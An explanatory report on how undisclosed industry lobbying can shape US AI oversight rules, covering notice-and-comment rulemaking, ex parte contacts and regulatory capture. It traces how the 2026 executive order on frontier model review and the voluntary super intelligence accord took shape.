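# Procedural safeguards against undisclosed industry influence on AI oversight rules

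## What is undisclosed industry influence, and where can it enter a rule?

Officials who write requirements for AI companies, such as testing models, reporting accidents or protecting systems from theft, usually know less about the technology than the companies do, so the two sides talk. Some of this happens in public hearings and published comments, but much of it happens in private meetings, telephone calls and emails. Influence is undisclosed when the public cannot see an interested party's attempt to shape a requirement in time to respond. US law has several procedural safeguards against this, including duties to publish proposed rules, register lobbyists and hand over documents on request. The most extensive ones apply to rules that agencies make. The main federal steps on frontier AI (the most capable models) in 2026 took other forms, and the form greatly affects how much of what a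 company argues in private becomes public.

### Four routes to a requirement

A statute passed by Congress and signed by the president binds every company it covers, and courts can enforce it. But statutes tend to be broad, and Congress has long left agencies to turn them into specific rules, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). These are called legislative rules, and they have the force of law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), an agency must normally publish a proposed rule, take written comments from anyone, and consider them before it issues the final rule. This process is called notice and comment.

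An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It binds agencies, but it binds a private company only as far as the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the government power over that company. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ("the 2026 order"), published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up frontier model review, in which the government assesses the most capable AI models before their wider release. Trump directed agencies to devise a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it, above which a model is a "covered frontier model". He also directed them to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners",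 the organisations allowed access ahead of general release. Under another clause, none of this may be read as authorising mandatory licensing, so a developer can decline.

In a voluntary agreement, companies make promises to the government that no law compels them to keep. Six companies and the president signed one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) points out. Trump met the executives over a closed-door lunch that day and posted the text on social media, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

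| Route | Who decides | What binds a company | Public's chance to answer a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president | The statute | Bills are public; hearings are up to Congress |
| Legislative rule | An agency, within powers Congress gave it | The rule, with the force of law | Notice and comment, in the normal case |
| Executive order | The president | Nothing directly, unless existing law supplies the power | No general legal duty to offer one |
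| Voluntary agreement | The companies and officials who sign | A promise, and the cost to reputation of breaking it | No general legal duty to offer one |

These routes overlap. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI built on voluntary commitments from 15 companies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), and Basu found in the 2026 accord a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". Wording that a company secures in a voluntary commitment can therefore reappear in a rule that binds its competitors, and by then officials may regard the point as settled. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of them then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Some interviewees feared that companies' own safety policies and the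 White House commitments were in effect setting the agenda for regulation.

### The stages at which a company can shape it

Industry influence can enter before drafting begins, when someone decides whether a problem deserves a requirement. Interviewees in 15 of the 17 interviews named this agenda-setting as an important channel for AI companies, more than named any other. They described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, or running workshops that framed which harms counted as serious. Much of this happens openly, in speeches and blog posts. The count reflects what experts believe and does not measure how far companies moved policy. Wei and colleagues chose interviews partly because most information about industry influence is not public.

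Definitions and thresholds are set during drafting, and a small change to them can decide whether a company has any duties at all. One European interviewee recalled industry efforts to raise the computing-power threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. In the 2026 order, Trump told agencies to design the review framework "with AI developers", which made company participation in the drafting official policy. The agencies did not publish what they wrote. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation released *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), whose signatories urged the president to make the framework public and develop it transparently.

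Public comment comes next, at least for a legislative rule. The agency opens a docket, the public file for that rulemaking, where companies and everyone else can submit comments. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments in 40 federal AI dockets and found that comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. They found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry overwhelm regulators with technical information. But citation counts miss a firm's unsourced statements about its own system, which may be what an agency most wants to hear. The researchers also could not see what the same firms said in meetings.

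An ex parte contact is a communication with officials about the substance of a rule that the agency does not place in the docket when it occurs. In a 2014 recommendation, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, advised against restricting these contacts before an agency publishes its proposal, because they help the agency gather facts and write a better draft. ACUS considered the risk more acute after the comment period closes, when a company can rebut its critics' comments in private and the critics may never learn that they need to reply. Leaving early contacts unrestricted makes sense if a comment period will follow, but an executive order or a voluntary agreement may never have one, in which case the entire process is unrestricted.

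The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, also reviews significant agency rules. A company that failed to persuade the agency can make the same argument to OIRA's officials. The White House writes executive orders itself, so their drafting and review are hard to separate.

Industry can also influence a rule after its text is final, when officials apply it to a particular company. Under the 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, determines which models count as covered frontier models, and developers work with the government to choose trusted partners. A developer might change the framework's effect, without changing its text, by persuading officials that its model falls below the threshold or that a favoured customer should be a trusted partner.

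### What counts as undisclosed influence

Under this definition, an attempt to influence a rule counts even if it fails. The definition covers any party with a stake, including trade unions, campaign groups and investors as well as AI developers. Whether influence counts as undisclosed also depends on when the information becomes public, because nobody can use a document that surfaces two years later to contest a requirement that officials have already adopted.

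Open lobbying is not undisclosed influence. A company that testifies at a hearing or files a signed comment is trying to shape the outcome where opponents can answer. Technical consultation, in which officials ask a company how something works, is undisclosed influence only if outsiders don't learn of the answer while it still matters. Bribery and lawful political donations are separate categories. A bribe is a payment in return for an official act, and it is a crime even if it is public. As an example of a donation, The Straits Times reported from federal election records that OpenAI executive Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president. Those records show the gift but don't cover any conversation with officials, and the gift does not prove that one took place.

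Regulatory capture, the term most often confused with all of these, is a condition in which rules serve the regulated industry at the public's expense because of that industry's influence. The modern theory goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss argue that later scholars diagnosed capture far too easily. They ask anyone alleging it to give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and to show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, ranging from weak capture, which still leaves the public better off with the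 regulation than without it, to strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced.

An example from Carpenter and Moss shows how hard it is to prove capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, predicting that the commission it created would come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only that one man, who may have had a stake in the matter, expected capture to happen. A record of a private call between an AI company and an official deserves the same caution.

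Even the first step, defining the public interest, is hard for AI. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what goals AI regulation should serve and got 14 different answers. Most did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many disliked how much influence it had. They worried more about weak rules or none than about strict rules that shut out newcomers. The study predates the 2026 order by two years. Carpenter has since suggested, in ProMarket, using the intent of statutes as one yardstick of the public interest. This helps when an agency is carrying out a statute, but much less with frontier model review, for which the president cited only the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general.

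Regulatory capture and undisclosed influence can therefore occur separately. An industry could capture a regulator in full public view, and a secret telephone call could improve a rule. Three hypothetical cases show what counts as undisclosed influence, the narrower idea.

Suppose an agency's draft rule sets a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, but the formula mistakenly counts some of that power twice. An engineer at an AI company, which has a stake in the rule, notices and emails the official in charge to get the formula changed. If the official puts the email in the docket while comments are still open, this is ordinary technical consultation. If the official changes the formula without disclosing the email, it is undisclosed influence, even though the change may well improve the rule. Disclosure matters even for a correction like this, because the new formula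 might drop the company's own model below the threshold, and a rival or a university laboratory might dispute that the old one was a mistake.

A chief executive might telephone the president about a draft order. Calls preceded the postponement of the 2026 order. Asking when the president will sign is not influence on the order's content, and ACUS likewise excludes questions about status and procedure from its advice on private contacts. Asking the president to strike a clause does count as influence, even if the president refuses or had already decided to strike it. If a newspaper reports the call the next morning, the public learns that it happened but perhaps not what the executive argued. If the president signs that afternoon, even a full transcript would come too late for the public to respond before the signing.

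The hardest case is a part-time government adviser who holds investments in AI companies and recommends a lighter test at an internal meeting. The ACUS recommendation covers contacts from outside government, not discussions within an agency, so it would not treat the adviser's remarks as ex parte contacts. They can still be undisclosed influence, because the definition depends on having a stake, which a government post does not remove. The advice counts if the requirement could affect the value of the adviser's holdings and the public cannot learn of the advice in time. Publishing a list of the adviser's investments would reveal the stake but not the advice. Meeting the definition does not prove that the investments motivated the advice, since the adviser might have recommended the same test without them. Presidents also need some advice in confidence.

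### Why officials need private information, and what secrecy does to it

AI companies hold much of the information that regulators need, such as how a model was trained, what it did in unreleased tests, and which safeguards failed. Publishing some of it would help attackers or competitors. ACUS accepts that private conversations may be indispensable in sensitive fields, and adds that people speak more candidly face to face and can go back and forth over a difficult point. The 2026 order provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection on similar grounds. If every exchange had to be public, officials would probably know less.

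The people who give policymakers expert information also stand to gain from it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognise their own ignorance and seek expertise from dominant technology companies that have their own interests at stake. This information can mislead even when it is true. A congressional interviewee told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which former senior officials, hired by a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed helpful expert information with points that suited the company. A listener without expertise cannot easily separate the two. Suppose a developer tells an agency that a proposed safety test would delay every release by six months. A rival that had run the test in two weeks could correct the figure, but only if it knew about the developer's claim.

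Secrecy therefore harms other companies as well as the public. AI firms disagree about regulation, and one former congressional staffer suggested to the same researchers that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them. The researchers also report that many industry players who support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. ACUS adds two harms that arise even when everyone is honest. Some groups get more access than others because officials lack the time to meet everybody, and a court reviewing the rule may never see information that influenced it.

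### Five questions for any safeguard

Safeguards differ in what they expose and when, so it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. What triggers it? The duty may depend on the type of decision, on who makes the contact, or on what they discuss.
2. At what stage does it apply? A duty that begins when an agency publishes a proposal misses everything said while officials were writing it.
3. Does it reveal the content of a contact, or only the fact? A visitor log with a name and a date tells an opponent whom to worry about. It gives the opponent no argument to answer.
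4. Can the public respond in time? If an agency relies on significant new information from a private contact, ACUS advises it to disclose the information and consider reopening the comment period, while warning that this can delay a rule considerably.
5. Who can enforce it? A court might set a rule aside, a prosecutor might bring a case, or there may be nobody with the power to act.

ACUS's own advice does well on most of these. It applies to any substantive contact from outside government. Once a proposal is published, ACUS asks agencies to disclose who met whom, when and where, with a written summary of what they said, and it allows for a public reply. The advice fails on enforcement because ACUS can only recommend, and each agency decides whether to adopt the policy. The 2026 order is also weak on enforcement. In its closing provisions, the president disclaimed any intention to create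 a right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, so an outsider who objects to how agencies wrote the review framework would have to find a legal basis elsewhere.

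## How did the 2026 US order on frontier model review take shape?

The 2026 order began with worries about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic limited its release for fear that hackers would use it against critical infrastructure. Officials from several departments then spent weeks negotiating an order (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). They disagreed about how strict to be and who should run the tests. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the government approves drugs, and the White House chief of staff rebuked him on social media. Both the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies wanted to run the tests.

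Companies took part from early on. According to *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post report, the White House wrote its draft with "extensive input from tech industry leaders". The report does not identify those leaders or describe what they asked for. The best-known contacts, the phone calls of May 21, came at the end of this longer and less visible exchange.

### From the first briefings to the signing

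The White House began giving industry officials details of the order on the night of Tuesday, May 19, according to four unnamed people cited in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the White House shared the draft itself. Earlier that week, officials had briefed David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the president's AI and crypto "czar" until March. One person told the Post that Sacks had told them he could live with the order but wanted a shorter window for companies to share their models.

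On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Some later accounts give the wrong dates. PPC Land (2026), for instance, dates the sharing of the draft to May 20 and the postponement to May 22, each a day late.

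The selected companies therefore had less than two days with the details before the planned signing. Everyone else had to rely on press descriptions until May 22, when Politico published a leaked copy in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026). Trump signed the revised order on June 2. The leak effectively gave the public 11 days to criticise the draft, but no official had to read or respond to the criticism.

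Private discussion of the order continued until the end. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that White House staff, Sacks and Trump talked about it on Monday, June 1, and that industry sources described negotiations as still going on the next morning. Sacks's opponents had time to answer his main objections, which newspapers had printed by May 22, but not whatever he said on June 1, because Axios reported that conversation only after the signing.

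### What changed in the text

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the whole draft, so it can be compared line by line with the signed text in the Federal Register. Only two differences are substantive, and both are in section 3, on frontier models.

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a developer releases a covered frontier model to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
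| Commerce Department's part in the consultations | Through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Through the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the NIST director |
| Mandatory licensing | Disclaimed | Disclaimed in identical words |
| Who determines which models the order covers | Director of the National Security Agency, after consultation | The same |
| Who designs the framework | Agencies, "with AI developers" | The same |
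| Who selects trusted partners | Developers and the government together | The same |

The remaining edits are stylistic, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government" and a corrected clause number. The lobbying firm BGR also found two notable differences. Its managing director Sean Cooksey, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, called the reduction to 30 days "a minor win for the tech industry" and judged the order otherwise substantially unchanged. Axios had described the May version as having "stricter requirements", but little besides the window was stricter.

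The window is a maximum, although SiliconANGLE reported that the draft asked for models "at least 90 days" before release. Under the actual wording, a developer could have offered a week's access or none. Press accounts also often describe the window as a period before public release, but trusted partners may get the model well before the public does. An official public draft could have cleared up such misunderstandings before companies and campaigners took positions on it.

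There were respectable reasons to shorten the 90-day window. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but accepted that 90 days was a real drawback in a fast-moving race. They cited the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months, and they doubted that the Commerce Department's testing centre had the resources to examine all the models that might be waiting for review. But a shorter period gives officials less time to find dangerous capabilities and prepare defences. Some companies had wanted only 14 days, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an Agence France-Presse story that credits The Information and other outlets.

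The change to the Commerce Department's role looks more like the result of a struggle within government. NIST is part of the department, so the signed text adds a cabinet secretary to a chain that had previously gone straight to an agency head. Kahn, citing the Post, reports that the department was fighting to keep its lead role in evaluating models. BGR notes the change but doesn't say who requested it.

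Axios, relying on one unnamed source, reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the National Economic Council's deputy director, had pushed for the licensing disclaimer. They may have, but the disclaimer was already in the May draft, so the calls of May 21 cannot have produced it. The same is true of two other successes the source attributed to Sacks, keeping the framework voluntary and limiting it to advanced models. Of the concessions Axios lists, only the shorter window appeared after the postponement.

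### Who favoured the draft, and who opposed it

The industry was divided. One person familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI supported the order, and Kahn reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for voluntary vetting. Neither account quotes a public statement by the companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the president to sign. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives wanted testing to be mandatory.

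Sacks became the draft's most prominent opponent. According to Semafor's unnamed sources, the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff were receptive to critics in the industry. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that one industry source asked why the Treasury should have a leading role in fixing software vulnerabilities, and whether the review would prevent companies from sharing a model with allied governments that also wanted to test it.

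The same Axios story quotes an unnamed source who dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", referring to people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the phrase to Sacks, but in the Axios story it came from the unnamed source, who was describing the views of both Sacks and the president.

Sacks did not hold a White House staff post in May. On March 26, Reuters reported that he was stepping down as czar because his time as a special government employee had ended. That temporary status limited him to 130 days of service, according to The Daily Signal. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a federal advisory committee, with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios was among the officials who drafted the order and briefed Sacks on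 it. The White House had also named Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, to the council.

This makes the contacts hard to classify. An official could reasonably describe the briefing as consultation with a presidential adviser, while a competing investor could describe it as early access for a venture capitalist. Both descriptions are accurate. Also, not every telephone call by a council member counts as the council's official advice.

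### How strong is the evidence about the calls?

Reports of the episode often run together five claims that have very different support.

| Claim | Strength of evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A contact took place | Fairly strong for Sacks; strong for Elon Musk and Zuckerberg, but not for a call before the decision | Unnamed officials for Sacks; statements by Musk and Meta for the other two |
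| What they said to Trump | Moderate for Sacks; weak for Musk and Zuckerberg | Unnamed sources |
| Why Trump postponed | Strong for the reason he gave; moderate for Sacks's influence | Trump's public remarks, plus unnamed sources |
| What text changed | Strong | The full leaked draft and the signed order |
| The contact caused the change | Weak to moderate for the shorter window; none for the disclaimer | One unnamed source, and the order of events |

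Reports differ on the time of Sacks's call. Gizmodo, citing Politico, says it was Wednesday night, while Gulf News, citing Politico and others, says Thursday morning. There may have been two conversations. Several news organisations reported his intervention, which makes it more credible, but they may have spoken to the same few officials.

The timing matters more for Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business xAI, and for Zuckerberg. Axios reported that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk and Meta confirmed the conversations and disputed only their timing. Musk replied on X that the story was false, that he still did not know what was in the order, and that the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards.

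*Silicon override* partly supports them. It opens by stating that calls from the two executives helped persuade Trump not to sign, but one of its sources later says the calls took place on Thursday afternoon. Trump had told reporters about the postponement that morning, according to Kahn and Gizmodo. If both times are right, the calls cannot have caused the postponement, although they could have hardened Trump's position afterwards. The same source recalls Trump telling his staff after the calls that the order could not move forward.

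*Silicon override* gives the fullest account of Sacks's arguments, based on unnamed officials. He reportedly warned that reviews would slow innovation, help China and delay small model updates, and that a future administration could abuse the system. Officials who had worked on the draft answered that 90 days was only an upper limit, that minor updates would not be delayed, and that the order would not bind a later president. The first two answers follow fairly directly from the scheme being voluntary. The third is less convincing, because Sacks worried that the government would have a review system in place that a later president could make compulsory.

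Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, without specifying which, and did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. The China argument resembles the one attributed to Sacks, but it was also a long-standing theme of the administration. An Axios source thought the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Another possible reason, which Gizmodo attributes to Politico, is that too few chief executives could attend the ceremony. Twelve days later Trump signed an order with the same review system, so he probably did not object to the system as a whole.

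The evidence that Sacks brought about the 30-day window goes beyond timing. He had asked for a shorter window before the postponement, he spoke to Trump the day before the signing, and Axios's source credited him with the result. But companies were asking for the same thing, and officials had their own arguments for a shorter review. Nobody has published a memo or marked-up draft showing who proposed 30 days. Such a document would considerably raise the grade of this evidence.

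### The framework that only some companies saw

The signed order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework. On August 4, White House staff went over it with invited companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended, according to sources cited in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

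It is unclear whether the agencies met their deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* called the framework "recently completed", but Forlini described it as a current draft and said it was unclear whether it was final. Some attendees suggested a further event. The meeting may have been a briefing on a final text, but if the text was still a draft, the companies there had a chance to change it that their uninvited competitors lacked.

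Three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House did not intend to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies. The White House declined to comment. The order classified the benchmarking process but did not require or prohibit publishing the framework. There may be good security reasons to withhold parts of it, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

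The meeting covered open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and Nvidia staff took part. Huang, who advocates such models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. Axios does not report what they discussed or how the framework treats open-source models. The timing is a reason to ask for the framework's text, but not evidence that Huang changed it. Without the text, open-source developers who were not at the meeting could not tell whether they had anything to object to.

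The government was already reviewing models case by case. Forlini reports that in June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market, then worked with the company on the models' security before allowing them back. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9. A company deciding whether to join the voluntary framework would have known about these cases and might have concluded that refusing was risky. This partly supports Sacks's warning that a voluntary review can work like a compulsory one, but the government imposed the export controls before the framework existed, so they did not depend on it.

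### The accord and the companies' own standards

A company executive, Zuckerberg, may have written the first draft of the accord. A single unnamed source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that he began thinking about it during a White House state dinner the week before the September 29 signing. He pitched the idea at the dinner, which was for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text, according to reports summarised by Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The sourcing is weaker than that headline suggests. If the account is correct, the whole process took about a week.

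Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Read the deal* that House Speaker Mike Johnson also attended. Basu reports that the accord called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

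The signatories had set no dates. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was responsible for follow-up and had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3, its leaders met with the six companies and agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the officials present, including the force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and Kratsios. Semafor reported the deadlines that day, citing an unnamed official, and the White House posted them on X that evening.

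Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

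The companies appear to be writing the minimum standards themselves. In the White House statement, quoted in the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post, the signatories "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls". This wording leaves unclear whether each company will write its own standards or all six will agree on a common text, and whether the task force must approve them.

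Neither Stan nor the Reuters story mentions any opportunity for public comment, and notice and comment would not normally apply to a company's internal standards. The White House disclosed more about the December meeting than about the May calls, naming the companies and publishing the outcome within hours. It did not publish what each company proposed or whether any asked for later dates or weaker terms. The companies promised to announce their roadmaps but not to publish their standards, which only had to be in place by the January deadline.

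## What does notice and comment require, and does it limit business influence?

If a federal agency had written the six companies' safety standards as a legislative rule, it would normally have had to go through notice and comment and be ready to defend the rule in court. The APA section that sets out this procedure, 5 U.S.C. § 553, makes it hard to add a private bargain to a rule at the last minute. It does much less about bargains that officials make before they publish anything, and agencies can sometimes avoid the procedure altogether.

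### The procedure step by step

An agency starts by publishing a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under section 553 in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the notice must state the time, place and nature of the proceedings and the agency's legal authority for the rule. It must also give the substance of the proposed rule or describe the issues involved, so an agency can in principle comply without publishing a full draft. The Providing Accountability Through Transparency Act of 2023 also requires the notice to link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words.

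The agency must then let "interested persons" submit written data, views or arguments. Section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period, and the agency usually decides whether to hold a hearing. It must consider the comments it receives and respond to the significant ones, as Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), two lawyers at Harvard's environmental law programme, explain in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*. It doesn't have to agree with them or adopt the position most commenters support.

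With the final rule, the agency publishes a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. These statements are often long, because the agency uses them to answer its critics. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. To amend or repeal a rule, an agency must go through the same steps.

People who believe the agency didn't follow the procedure can challenge the rule in court, where judges compare it with the agency's record, including the comments. The threat of a lawsuit pushes agencies to meet their duty to respond, because a court may strike down the whole rule if the agency ignored a well-supported objection. But a group that doesn't comment during the comment period usually cannot raise its objection later. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, held that public interest groups had given up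 several objections to an air pollution rule because they had not filed written comments.

*The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that the Supreme Court has described notice and comment as giving people fair warning and a chance to be heard, and giving the agency a chance to avoid errors. These purposes do not include revealing who has been talking to officials. Section 553 has no rule on private conversations with officials, and courts and agencies have only partly filled that gap.

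### Why a late private bargain is hard to adopt

Judges have added two duties that section 553 does not spell out. One is that a final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning roughly that people could have seen the change coming and commented on it. An agency that wants to go further must publish a new proposal and take comments again. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit threw out an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on pollution monitoring because the agency had "flip-flopped" after the comment period. A change can fail this test even if a commenter suggested it. In 1991 the same court ruled against EPA on issues that commenters had raised but the agency had left out of its notice.

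The other duty is to disclose the data behind a proposal early enough for people to criticise it. The D.C. Circuit established this in 1973 in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus*, a case about emission limits for cement plants. The duty can cover a single document. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) cites a 2002 case in which the court sent a wildlife permit back to the Fish and Wildlife Service because the public could not see a map of the land meant to offset the damage. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, objected in 2008 that the text of the APA contains no such duty. A future court could therefore narrow it.

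Suppose an agency proposes that an outside laboratory must test every AI model above some threshold. After the comment period closes, a developer privately persuades officials to let companies test their own models, and gives them confidential figures showing that outside tests would cost too much. If the proposal never mentioned self-testing, a court would probably find that the final rule was not a logical outgrowth of it. If the agency relied on the figures without publishing them, opponents could challenge that too. To adopt the developer's idea without these legal risks, the agency would have to publish the idea and the evidence for it, and let the laboratories reply.

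Smaller bargains could still survive both doctrines. An agency that asked in its proposal whether some companies should be allowed to test their own models could adopt self-testing without a second round of comment. Neither doctrine would require it to disclose who suggested the idea. It would only need to give a public reason that a court found adequate. Courts also apply these doctrines only when somebody sues. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that only 8% were challenged in court.

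### Rules that skip the comment period

Section 553 does not apply to matters involving a "military or foreign affairs function" of the United States, or to agency management, personnel, public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. An agency can also skip notice and comment for rules about its own organisation and procedure, for interpretive rules, where it explains how it reads existing law, and for general statements of policy, where it explains how it intends to use its discretion.

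Interpretive rules and policy statements do not have the force of law, which is the justification for letting agencies write them without public comment. They can still be worth lobbying over. A company may follow a policy statement to stay on good terms with the agency. Wagner and colleagues also point out that a change to guidance or enforcement practice can substantially alter how a binding rule works, without public notice.

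The military and foreign affairs exception can be read very broadly. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that agency efforts to control the border or immigration qualified for an APA exception, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process*. In 2026 a federal district court rejected a similar argument in a case about a rule on immigration appeals. The court observed that the government's theory would cover essentially any immigration rule, and it struck down the parts of the rule that needed notice and comment. The government has appealed. An equally broad reading of "military" could cover almost any rule on AI and cyber security. ACUS once proposed limiting the exception to matters that an executive order specifically requires to be kept secret, but Congress has not adopted the change.

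Agencies more often use the "good cause" exception, which lets them skip notice and comment when it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", if they publish their reasons with the rule. A government manual from 1947 gives the example of an accident investigation that shows air safety rules need to change at once. Courts read the exception narrowly. They generally accept "unnecessary" only where the agency has no choice about what to do or the public has little interest in the rule, and they expect evidence when an agency says delay would be dangerous.

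An agency with good cause often issues an interim final rule, which binds people immediately, and takes comments afterwards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), examined 116 major interim final rules issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of them and cited the military and foreign affairs exception for only three. They asked for comments on all but one of the 116, but did not follow up 64 of them with a final rule. Many of the 116 dealt with the COVID-19 pandemic, when agencies had obvious reasons to hurry. Late comments are better than none, but critics then have to persuade the agency to change or withdraw a rule that companies may already have spent money complying with.

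### Good cause since 2025

In a White House memorandum of April 9, 2025, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, Trump told agencies to use the good-cause exception to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment. He argued that keeping an unlawful regulation is "clearly contrary to the public interest" and that comments are unnecessary where a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. The memorandum lists ten Supreme Court decisions for agencies to check their regulations against. In October 2025 the White House budget office repeated the instruction and encouraged agencies to take a broad view of which regulations are facially unlawful, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025).

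The second justification is sound when a court has struck down the very regulation an agency is repealing, because comments could not change the outcome. It is much weaker when the agency itself infers from a decision on another matter that its rule is unlawful. Hart-Curran and Kranz give the example of *Loper Bright*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The decision concerns how courts interpret statutes, and the justices expressly left in place earlier rulings upholding agency actions. Even if an agency has correctly concluded that a rule is unlawful, it may be able to repair part of the rule instead of repealing all of it, and commenters could help it choose.

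The precedents are mixed. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit required an agency to use notice and comment to repeal a rule, even though the agency had adopted the rule defectively. But early in 2026 it rejected a claim that an agency had not properly explained a change of position, because the judges agreed with the agency's new reading of the law and thought the law left the agency no discretion. That case may help the administration, but only where an agency has no choice.

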